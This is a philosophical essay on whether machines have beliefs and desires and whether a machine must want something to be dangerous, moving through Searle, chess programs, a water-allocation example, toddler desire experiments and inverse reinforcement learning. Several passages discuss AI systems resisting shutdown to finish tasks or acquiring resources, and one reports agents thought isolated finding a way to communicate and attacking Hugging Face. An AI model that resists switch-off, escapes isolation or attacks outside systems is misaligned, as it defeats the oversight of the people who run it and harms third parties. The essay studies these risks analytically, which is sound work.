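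Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *AI Wellbeing* and argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires. They start from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the action-based theory of desire. Stalnaker also defines belief in terms of action, and neither definition refers to feelings or brains. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

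Their main example is the "language agent", a language model within a larger program that stores its observations, goals and plans as text. Researchers placed several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Little besides that goal connects these conversations, so by Stalnaker's definition the agent wanted to hold the party.

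A person wrote that goal into the agent's file, so Searle would say we are only extending our own purposes to our tools. But people get goals from other people too, and a goal can guide someone's behaviour wherever it came from. A more serious worry is that real desires are fairly stable, while a model may act differently when somebody rewords a request. Researchers can measure how consistent models are.

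Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find the rival theories, which tie desire to felt pleasure, less plausible. If advanced aliens made contact with us, we could probably tell that they had beliefs and desires even if we were unsure whether they were conscious. The example makes it easier to accept desire without feeling, but someone who thinks desire has to be felt could reply that we would only be guessing about the aliens' desires.

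### How training could give a state a subject matter

Even if a machine has states that work like beliefs, Searle can still ask what makes them about anything. One answer is that they get their meaning from their relations to each other. A state might stand for kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* defends a view of this kind, on which the meaning of an expression is the role it plays in the whole system of expressions, and denies Searle's third premise. A language model has a vast number of such links. But the same structure can fit different subjects. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the logical pattern of the word "and" also describes a circuit in an electrical panel.

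Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not really add, since people do the adding with their help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a state's history matters, with natural selection and learning playing a crucial part in giving it genuine content. On this view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a person, the copy would have no real beliefs, because it would lack the right history. Most machines lack that history too, but the view seems to leave room for a machine that learns.

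Schank's group wrote their restaurant script by hand, whereas training shapes a language model's internal states according to how well they help it predict what people write. Suppose one state becomes active when somebody shows signs of wanting quiet, and training strengthened it because it helped with those predictions. A theory like Dretske's gives us some reason to say that the state is about people who want quiet. But it may only be about the words such people use.

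An argument by Hattiangadi and Schoubye seems to support the objection. If people wrote the same sentences as English speakers, in a language with the same grammar but very different meanings, a model trained on their text would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. So the weights alone cannot determine what the model's words are about. But philosophers who explain meaning by causal links to the world already accept this, because they think the same inner state can be about different things in different surroundings.

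### "The user wants a quiet hotel"

A woman tells a travel assistant that she has slept badly all week and needs a room in Lisbon before an early meeting. The assistant, a language model with a file for notes, writes "the user wants a quiet hotel" and rules out a cheap place above a nightclub.

Searle would say that the model understands nothing, because the note is about a hotel only to somebody who reads it, like the card about feather pillows. A defender of the systems reply could say that the model and its notes understand the sentence together, if the program is of the right kind. Defenders of the robot reply would want some connection with actual noise, such as a microphone in the street, which a model trained only on text lacks.

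Dreyfus and Haugeland would object that noise has never kept the assistant awake, so it may not see why quiet matters so much to her. But if Lenman is right about the saucer of mud, one can know exactly what somebody wants without seeing the appeal. The assistant could then understand the sentence but understand her reasons poorly.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what "quiet" means here, since a hotel that is quiet for central Lisbon might be noisy for a village. The woman presumably has some standard in mind, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open that a model's use of a word like "tall" might take its standard from the user's prompt. But their general argument would still imply that the note has no meaning of its own, only the ersatz meaning a reader gives it.

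On Dennett's and Stalnaker's accounts, the assistant believes that she wants a quiet hotel if it reliably does things like ask for a room at the back, warn her about building work next door, and reconsider the cheap hotel when she mentions that she has good earplugs. A bare language model that produces the sentence once, as a likely continuation of some text, gives far less evidence of such a belief. On the accounts based on training, the model understands the sentence if its internal state tracks people who want quiet and not just their vocabulary. Sensible responses to cases unlike those in its training text would be some evidence that it does.

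The case that such an assistant understands the sentence is stronger than the case that it doesn't. It represents an outcome as what this woman wants and can use that representation to deal with new circumstances, which is the third of the four levels of understanding. Searle's argument counts against this only if a state cannot be about anything unless something inside the machine is aware of what the state is about, and he assumes this more than he shows it.

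Although the assistant does not need to want quiet for itself, it may need to want something, because Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire. A system with no desires, even in his undemanding sense, would have no beliefs about what she wants. He could therefore agree with Haugeland that a program without wants understands nothing, and still hold that a steady disposition to find her a suitable room counts as a want.

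## Chess programs and whether a machine must want something to be dangerous

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue probably didn't share Kasparov's strong desire to win, or want anything at all. Chess programs have since become a standard example in arguments about whether a machine must want something to be dangerous.

A chess program lists the moves it could make, the possible replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. It gives each resulting position a number based on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the kings. Then it works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that leads to the lowest number. Suppose one move allows replies worth +5 or −3, and another allows replies worth +1 or +2. The program plays the second, because its worst result is +1 rather than −3.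 *Philosophical Implications AI Chess*, an essay on computer chess, gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second.

Nothing in this procedure represents an opponent who wants to win. The program makes the same assumption about replies whether it is playing Kasparov, a child or another program, and would keep making it about somebody who was trying to lose, though one could call the assumption a crude model of an opponent's goal. The program can also play superbly without detecting what people see in a position. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game from April 2025 between two leading programs, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, in a match that Stockfish won. Stockfish scored its position as essentially a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, an arrangement that the attacker's pieces cannot get into, as a human player could readily see.

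### Searle on Deep Blue and malice

In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), an essay in The New York Review of Books, Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. Searle denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. To play and win, he argued, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and, for instance, that a knight threatened his queen.

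Searle made the same argument about motives. The fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us assumes real malice, which he thought was impossible without consciousness. In his view, such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Here Searle goes beyond the Chinese room's argument about understanding to draw a conclusion about safety, much as Brooks did when he said that deliberate harm requires intent.

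This rests on a distinction that Ned O'Gorman explains in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage depend on people's attitudes. Searle puts a machine's computation in the second group. On his view, Deep Blue won only because people treat what it did as winning, just as a banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it as worth that much.

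Searle accepted that unconscious machines could be dangerous. He could easily imagine somebody programming robots to kill every human in sight, but in that case the malice belongs to the programmer. He thought it was unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us on their own. His reassurance therefore depends on whether a machine can do serious harm when neither it nor anybody behind it wants the harm done.

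The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks Searle is wrong to put inner processes before behaviour, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes him as writing that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". The criticism is a little unfair, since Searle was describing what it would take to build an artificial brain, which behaviour alone may well not settle. But behaviour is plainly relevant to danger, because even though Searle's simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, a program that simulates a trader sends real orders to an exchange.

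### Harm that nobody intends

In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading programs made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. Rob Bensinger uses this example in MIRI's reply to Searle. The programs were good at doing something their programmers had never meant them to do, and they did it without malice.

Bostrom had already written in a footnote that he made no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He believed it could, but considered the question irrelevant to his concerns. According to Bensinger, Bostrom's argument assumes only that faulty code can have effects in the world, that people could build a counterpart of Deep Blue that plans for the world at large, and that a mismatch between the code people intended and the code they wrote would not necessarily stop such a machine from working.

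The Knight Capital loss supports the first and third assumptions but not the second, because the trading programs did not plan around anyone who tried to stop them. Bensinger's other example comes closer to supporting the second. He imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. This person would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how well it does so, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player". Whenever the person found a safer square, Deep Blue would calculate a new move. But someone else built the board, fixed the rules and connected the knight. Bensinger accepts that a machine acting in the wider world would have to learn the rules of each environment for itself.

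One can agree with Searle about minds and still reject his conclusion about danger. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think and are no cleverer than a toaster. He thought the pressing problem was what people's surroundings increasingly enable these systems to do.

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that if cheap drones were flying around killing people, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or a program directed them. He concluded that society should control the drones and that worrying about autonomous software is a distraction. But the software would matter a good deal to people in hiding, because a program that could plan would search for them.

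### An objective that leaves something out

The AI researcher Stuart Russell replied to Lanier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). His main concern was machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective, not "spooky emergent consciousness". If the objective depends on only some of the quantities a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, presented Russell's comment as describing its own position.

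Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a valley's farms, which get *x*, and its households, which get *y*. The households need 19 units. The harvest in tonnes is 10√*x*, so each extra unit of water adds less than the one before. Somebody tells the program to maximise the harvest but does not mention the households.

| Water for farms (*x*) | Water for households (*y*) | Harvest (10√*x*) |
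|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 83.7 tonnes |
| 81 | 19 | 90 tonnes |
| 100 | 0 | 100 tonnes |

The program gives the farms all the water. Most people would give up a tenth of the harvest to keep the taps running, but cutting off the households adds ten tonnes to the harvest, and nothing in the program's objective counts against doing so. The program has no grudge against the people in the houses and may not even represent them, since *y* is just the water that the farms do not get.

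A weaker program would have done less harm because it would have searched less thoroughly. If it could only compare giving the farms 50, 60 or 70 units, it would choose 70 and leave the households more than they need.

An engineer could add a rule that *y* must be at least 19. The program would then give the farms 81 units and produce 90 tonnes. But if it could also pump water out of a nearby marsh, and no rule protected the marsh, it would drain the marsh next. Russell's "often" is an important qualification. The program's objective would not lead it to repaint the pump house, because the colour does not affect the harvest. And if thirst made the farm workers harvest less, the program would leave them some water because doing so would increase the harvest.

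Russell also made the more contentious claim that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. If the program in the valley could foresee that an engineer was about to switch it off, it would count the interruption as lost tonnes. But it would need to represent the engineer and its own operation, and have some way to interfere, and dividing water requires none of these.

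### Whether Stockfish wants to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. They write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary." In their online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they use "wanting" to mean reliably steering the world towards some outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes, with or without feelings. They expect that a superintelligence could do this without being conscious, and in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* they compare it to a robot arm, which works without the blood a human arm needs.

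Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting* puts a thermostat near the bottom of the scale, because one whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F will keep the heater running forever. A wasp that abandons a failing routine ranks higher, and an animal that can imagine a result and look for ways to reach it ranks higher still. The paper also distinguishes a machine's aims from its makers'. Deep Blue steered chess games toward wins, while its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion.

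*Consciousness Still Matters*, a November 2026 essay in The Hinternet, rejects the remark about the dictionary. It argues that whether a machine really wants things matters for predicting what it will do, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines will awaken. To establish this, one would have to name something that a machine with real wants would do and an equally skilful machine without them would not. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the dangerous behaviour follows from skilful steering alone.

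The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describes one such difference in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He imagines a robot that loses its skills when it does not use them and risks overheating when it does. Because its existence would be precarious, it would care about everything it did. It would put its own existence ahead of its owner's goals, and might ask to leave a task until tomorrow. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that a machine could instead start to pursue survival as a means to other goals. He thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it.

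These accounts lead to different predictions. A chess program protects its queen because a queen is useful, and gives it up when doing so improves its position. A machine that valued its own survival only as a means would likewise let itself be destroyed whenever that helped the task, but Di Paolo's robot would not. So whether a machine really wants something can matter for predicting what it does, and Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss that question too quickly. But a machine without real wants can still be dangerous. If both machines could foresee being switched off halfway through a task and could prevent it, both would have a reason to, since the robot would be trying to stay alive and the other machine to finish the task.

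Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that agents will behave as Hinton expects. She argues that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources. But people show this restraint because they also want other things, such as to keep their friends and get home for dinner, whereas the program in the valley has no goal except the harvest. Mitchell does accept that a system with access to somebody's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

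### Goals beyond the chessboard

If Kasparov had walked off with the pieces during a match, the chess computer Deep Blue would have done nothing to get them back. But the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a simple chess program could, in the right circumstances, seize resources or harm people to reach its goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) calls this a major mistake.

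In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg define desire by its role in action, so they are willing to say that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has desires. But it desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play. They call a desire "productive" if it can guide behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a new desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire can produce only desires about moves, however well it plays.

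Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised machine will not turn into a general agent by itself. But they accept that people could give a machine a productive desire from the start, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Their argument is a good reason not to fear Stockfish, but it does little to show that systems people deliberately build to pursue broad goals are safe.

Soares thinks that machines able to complete long, difficult tasks will also want things, in a purely behavioural sense. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he observes that nobody says a blender "wants" to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. A system that abandoned its task at every setback would never finish a large project in a world full of surprises. An article in *Communications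 of the ACM* objects to treating a goal as a will, and remarks that nobody thinks a printer printing blank pages is driven to consume all available resources. The printer doesn't want anything by Soares's test either, because it does not go looking for more paper.

A reader's comment on Soares's essay raises a better objection. A system might be good at saying which action would maximise some quantity without wanting to maximise it, and one could test this by asking it about a different quantity. A chess program fits this description well. If a programmer reversed the sign of its scores, the same search would look for losing moves. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* similarly contrasts the goals of AI systems with the drives of evolved creatures, which are not negotiable and do not change with context. But the objection works only while the system just gives answers. If somebody connects it to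 a program that carries out each answer, checks the result and asks again, the combination will keep pursuing whatever goal it has been set.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, would still deny that the combination wants anything. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he argues that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of a system's training and not evidence of independent agency. This may explain where the behaviour comes from, but it does not make the behaviour easier to stop.

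Such behaviour now occurs outside fixed games. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) reports that 1,200 OpenAI agents, thought to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who believes that consciousness requires biology, told Nautilus that such systems can do extraordinary things without the beginnings of an inner life. If he is right, a machine can pursue goals in the open world without feeling any desire, though it would still want things according to the action-based theory of desire.

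Godfrey-Smith may be wrong, and great ability may depend on something like consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* (November 2026) discusses a plan by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel to build AI that is capable but not conscious. One way would be to remove a structure in Claude that resembles the "global workspace", which many researchers link to consciousness in humans. But without that structure, Claude can no longer reason across multiple steps. The resemblance does not prove that Claude is conscious, and Searle would certainly have denied that it is. But he ruled out real malice in machines only because they are not conscious, so if capable planning did require consciousness, his reassurance would fail for a different reason.

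## Toddlers, broccoli and understanding a desire one does not share

A machine might need wants of its own to understand ours, even if it can be dangerous without them. The closest evidence comes from people, who constantly deal with others whose tastes differ from their own. One experiment suggested that children can do this before most of them can say "want".

### Crackers and broccoli

In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to try two foods, Goldfish crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both. With half the children, she looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli. With the other half, she did the reverse, saying "Eww!" over the crackers and "Mmm!" over the broccoli. Then she held out her hand midway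 between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Neither her hand nor her eyes showed which food she meant, so the child had to rely on her earlier reactions.

| Age | Offered any food | Gave what the adult liked (crackers) | Gave what the adult liked (broccoli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 26 of 81 | 72% (13 of 18) | 12.5% (1 of 8) |
| 18 months | 55 of 78 | 76% (22 of 29) | 69% (18 of 26) |

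The younger children mostly offered crackers, whatever the adult had liked. The older ones usually gave broccoli to an adult who had enjoyed it and rarely to one who had not. About four in five of the older children did not yet use a word for desire. Six children held out food and then snatched it back, but only when both they and the adult liked it. Repacholi and Gopnik took this as a sign that these children knew what the adult wanted and did not want to give it up.

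This famous result is based on small numbers. Two-thirds of the 14-month-olds gave the adult nothing, and refusals were most common when she had enjoyed the broccoli, so the 12.5% figure comes from eight children. Results among the 18-month-olds differed by age. When the adult's taste differed from their own, 11 of the 12 older ones gave her the broccoli, while the younger ones did no better than chance, with 7 of 14 correct.

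*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) repeated the harder version of the test, in which the adult likes food the child does not, with 55 infants between 14 and 17 months old. Only 15 gave the adult the food she liked. The other 40 then watched two adults react to toys. Half saw the adults like different toys, and half saw them like the same ones. When tested again immediately, 7 of the 20 infants in each group gave the adult the food she liked. A day later, 15 of the 20 who had seen the adults disagree did so, compared with 7 of the 20 who had seen them agree.

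The training was based on a proposal by Lucas and colleagues in *The Child as Econometrician* (2014). They suggested that infants start by assuming everyone likes the same things, which is simple and often true, and drop this assumption as they meet people with different tastes. The training result fits this proposal, but it comes from a small sample, and it is not obvious why the benefit took a day to appear.

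Other evidence makes 18 months look early. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their children understood that other people might like broccoli even if the child did not. From about a thousand replies, they estimated that half of children understand this at 28 or 29 months. Parents may miss an ability that only a well-designed test reveals, but they see far more of their children than an experimenter does. In *A Re-examination of the Broccoli Task* (2018), Ted Ruffman and colleagues cast doubt on the original claim about 18-month-olds, and Hobbs and Spelke (2015) described the evidence on desire and helping in the second year as conflicting. In *Do infants understand false beliefs*, Dörrenberg, Edwards and colleagues describe a replication crisis in the related research on false beliefs. Even so, *The contributions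 of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) still gives 18 months as the age at which children take this first step.

Psychologists also disagree about what a child who passes the test has understood. According to *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, the child needs only to realise that this adult and broccoli "go together", which is closer to predicting from a pattern than to representing a want. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe a related view that children under four have a sophisticated idea of what is objectively desirable but do not understand a desire as one person's own perspective. But Schuenemann and colleagues (2022) found that young children could reason about wicked desires, which look attractive only to the person who has them, as easily as about other desires.

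Toddlers have trouble with other people's points of view in some settings. Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects*, showed 14- and 15-month-olds a man reaching for a picture of a face that was upright for him but upside down for them. In seven experiments with 206 toddlers, they found no sign that the toddlers thought his goal depended on how the pictures looked to him. Toddlers of the same age did understand his goal when it depended on whether he could see a picture at all.

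The dispute over the age at which children pass the test matters less to the question about machines than to child psychology. Even if no 18-month-old passes, older children and adults understand that somebody can enjoy a food they themselves find disgusting. It is harder to work out how they understand this, and whether they could do so without having desires.

### Simulation and theory

The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed simulation theory in the 1980s. They argue that we understand other people by using our own minds as a model. Suppose Tom, who hates the sea, wonders whether his sister will accept a job on the coast. He pretends to have her beliefs about the job and her love of sailing, then uses his own decision-making to choose whether to accept, without acting on the result. If he decides to accept, he predicts that she will too.

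Goldman supported the theory with a question from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees get stuck in traffic on the way to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, but Tees's was late and left only five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man was more upset, 96% chose Tees. Goldman thought these people had probably imagined themselves in each man's place, since it was unlikely that they all knew a psychological law about near misses.

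Gopnik and the psychologist Henry Wellman defend the rival "theory-theory", which holds that we understand people by applying knowledge about minds that we learn and revise much as scientists revise a theory. Tom knows that his sister loves sailing and that people tend to take jobs that let them do what they love, so he can infer, without pretending anything, that she will accept. Repacholi and Gopnik called the toddlers' idea of desire "genuinely theoretical" because the children learned something from the adult's face in one situation and used it to predict what she would want in another.

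Both accounts can explain the broccoli experiment. A simulationist can say that the 14-month-olds consulted their own tastes without adjusting them, and the 18-month-olds had learned to pretend to like broccoli. A theory-theorist can say that the younger children had a theory that everybody wants the same things, and the older ones had a better theory. The infants in the training study may have acquired a new theory or learned when to adjust what they pretend.

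In *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, Atance, Belanger and Meltzoff (2010) asked children aged three to five to choose a gift for their mothers, who wanted something different from what the children wanted. The children chose better if their own desires had already been satisfied. Simulationists expect unsatisfied desires to cause errors, since a person's own wants could influence the simulation, but a strong want could also distract a child who was applying a theory.

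The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used an experiment by Ellen Langer to argue against simulation theory, which holds that we predict other people's choices by running the same decision-making that they use. Langer found that office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to part with it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96. Most people find this surprising, but they should have expected it if simulation theory were right. Simulationists reply that imagining a ticket is a poor substitute for having picked one, so the simulation began from the wrong inputs.

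Children's forecasts raise a similar difficulty. *What will you want tomorrow* describes research in which three- to seven-year-olds ate pretzels until they were thirsty and then said whether they would want pretzels or water the next day. They also answered for a thirsty experimenter who usually preferred pretzels. They were right about the experimenter more often than about themselves, which would be odd if they predicted her wants by first consulting their own. But they did not reliably choose pretzels for either, so the result is only modest evidence against simulation.

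### What each account implies for a creature with no desires

Even if simulation theory is right, a creature that wants nothing might still be able to predict what the sister will do, though it has no love of anything on which to model her love of sailing. A simulation mainly needs a working system for making decisions. A navigation program has no destination of its own, yet it will plan a route to any address that somebody types in. A creature with a similar planning system could take the sister's goals as input, work out what they would lead her to do, and treat the result as a prediction about her.

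Whether this would amount to understanding her desire depends on the version of simulation theory. Goldman holds that we recognise our own mental states by introspection and then attribute similar states to others. A creature that had never wanted anything would have no desire of its own to recognise, so it could predict that she will take the job without having any idea what wanting it is. Gordon denies that simulation depends on introspection, so on his version such a creature has a better chance of understanding her desire.

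Theory-theory is more encouraging, because knowledge of a desire can be just as accurate in someone who does not share it. A man can learn enough about pregnancy to be a good midwife. But children may build their theories partly from their own desires. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that when adults fail to grasp what toddlers want, the toddlers discover that desires are invisible, and that clashes with other people teach them that desires differ. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff have also argued that newborns match the expressions they see to sensations in their own bodies.

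The order in which children learn about desires is consistent with the idea that they start from their own. From the parents' replies, Hoicka and colleagues estimated that half of children are aware of their own desires by eight or nine months, well over a year before half understand that other people's may differ. That doesn't show that the later ability depends on the earlier one. Even if children must start from their own desires, a machine might learn a theory of desire from people who have already worked it out and written it down.

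Most researchers now favour some mixture of the two accounts. Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) gives simulation the main role but allows that people also rely on theory. Nichols and Stich, in *Mindreading* (2003), think we find out what a person wants from information about them, such as their words and expressions, and then use our own planning system to work out how they will try to get it. Heal limits simulation to following another person's reasoning and accepts that other predictions, such as how somebody will behave when drunk, need a theory.

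On a mixed account, a creature without desires would probably understand some things about people well and others poorly. If Nichols and Stich are right, it could gather evidence about the sister's goals and plan on her behalf. It might do worse where people rely on imagining how they would feel, as they seem to with Crane and Tees, unless it had learned about near misses some other way.

### Colour without sight

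People blind from birth offer a test of how much somebody can understand about an experience they have never had. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke thought a blind person could learn facts about colours but would not really understand colour.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people born blind with two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour easiest to put into words, so the blind participants had not simply memorised what others told them. Their answers suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

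Kim and colleagues followed this with *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants knew fewer facts about colours but had much the same understanding of why things have the colours they do, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke's view predicts.

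This is good evidence that people can reason well about an experience they have never had. A person who has never craved a cigarette could presumably understand a smoker by knowing what causes the craving and what it leads people to do. But somebody born blind can still hear, touch and taste, and so knows what it is to perceive something. A creature with no desires is more like a person who has never had any senses, and no experiment has studied such a person. The blind participants could also learn from sighted people, who had built the relevant knowledge into a shared language.

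### Reading distress without minding it

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse. In *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath* (1996), James Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders short stories in which characters say things they don't literally mean, such as white lies and double bluffs. Participants had to explain these remarks, which requires working out what the character thinks or wants. The two groups did equally well.

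A year later, Blair and colleagues showed slides to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others and measured how much their skin sweated. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but normally to threatening pictures. The two studies suggest that someone can work out another person's state of mind without being much moved by it. Both studies were small, though, and explaining a white lie is a different task from working out what a frightened person wants.

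Later research suggests the separation is less sharp. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully or in rejection. The offenders showed less activity in areas that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank markedly. So the offenders may be able to simulate others' feelings but seldom do so unprompted.

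Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) found something similar in a study of 106 male prisoners. The men looked at pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls and reported how many dots they could see. People usually slow down if the figure can see a different number, even though its view is irrelevant to the task. The psychopathic prisoners did not show this effect, but when the researchers asked them to count the dots from the figure's point of view, they performed much like the others.

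A machine that did not care about people might behave in the same way, working out what a person wants when asked but otherwise failing to take it into account. But these studies are not evidence about a creature without desires, because psychopathic people want many things, including money, status and revenge. They seem to lack mainly a concern for others, and they can draw on their other desires when they try to understand a victim.

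### From one missing desire to all of them

None of this implies that a creature with no desires could understand them. A person can learn an unfamiliar word from a good dictionary because they know the words in its definition, but someone who knew no words could learn nothing from it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point about trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. Perhaps people understand an unfamiliar desire by relating it to their own desires, which a creature without any could not do.

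Brain injury provides the closest human case. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen (1983) described a woman who lay alert in bed after a stroke but hardly moved or spoke. After she recovered, she said she could follow conversations at the time but had felt no will to reply, and that nothing had mattered to her. If her memory was right, understanding speech does not require much present desire. But she had wanted things all her life before the stroke, and nobody tested whether she could work out what her visitors wanted.

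The broccoli experiment suggests one way a machine without desires could understand what humans want. To work out what the adult wanted, the toddlers had to connect her expression with a food, and that food with her request. Their own taste for crackers didn't help and may have misled the younger ones. If no particular desire helps with such an inference, perhaps a creature with no desires at all could make it. The weakness of this argument is that it covers how children apply the idea of wanting but not how anyone could have acquired it, which is the dictionary problem.

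A stronger argument starts from the action-based theory of desire. If that theory is right, understanding a want means knowing how it combines with beliefs to guide action. One can know this without having the want, just as an accountant can understand bankruptcy without being bankrupt. This also solves the dictionary problem, because a creature could learn how people's wants, beliefs and actions are connected by observing people, without first having a want of its own.

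If desires have to be felt, a creature that had never felt one would not know what wanting is like, just as someone born blind does not know what red looks like. Even if it knew that one patient wanted a cigarette and another wanted to see her daughter, it might therefore misjudge how much more the second want matters. But people reveal how strongly they want something by what they say and what they will give up for it, so the creature would have some evidence to correct its mistakes.

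The creature might still have to want something, since Stalnaker's version of the action-based theory allows no beliefs without desires, but its wants could be few and quite unlike ours. The toddlers needed some motive too. Repacholi and Gopnik thought that the 18-month-olds who gave the adult nothing probably lacked motivation, not understanding, and toddlers whose parents described them as sociable were somewhat more likely to hand her food.

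## Programs that infer a person's goals from behaviour

If a machine without desires can learn how wants lead people to act, it can also infer what people want from what they do. Computer scientists have been writing programs that do this since about 2000. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses the usual training by starting with the behaviour and looking for a reward function that the behaviour serves.

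*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Two require knowing what the person would do in every situation, while the third needs only a limited number of observed sequences of actions. A reward function, unlike a copy of the person's behaviour, can still guide a machine when conditions change, as when the dishwasher is full for the first time. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used GPS records to estimate how much drivers cared about some twenty features of a route. Their program could recommend routes and predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

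Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among them, they preferred reward functions that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, but this preference is not based on evidence about the person. Their method also assumes that the person makes no mistakes.

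### Two steps toward the coffee

Later programs allow for mistakes by working with probabilities. They rely on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given what the person did, is proportional to the goal's prior probability (how probable it was beforehand) multiplied by the probability of those actions if the person has that goal. To calculate the probability of the actions, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that they choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is how much the action helps with the goal. The number β measures how reliably the person pursues the goal. If β is large, they almost always take the best action, and if it is zero, they act at random.

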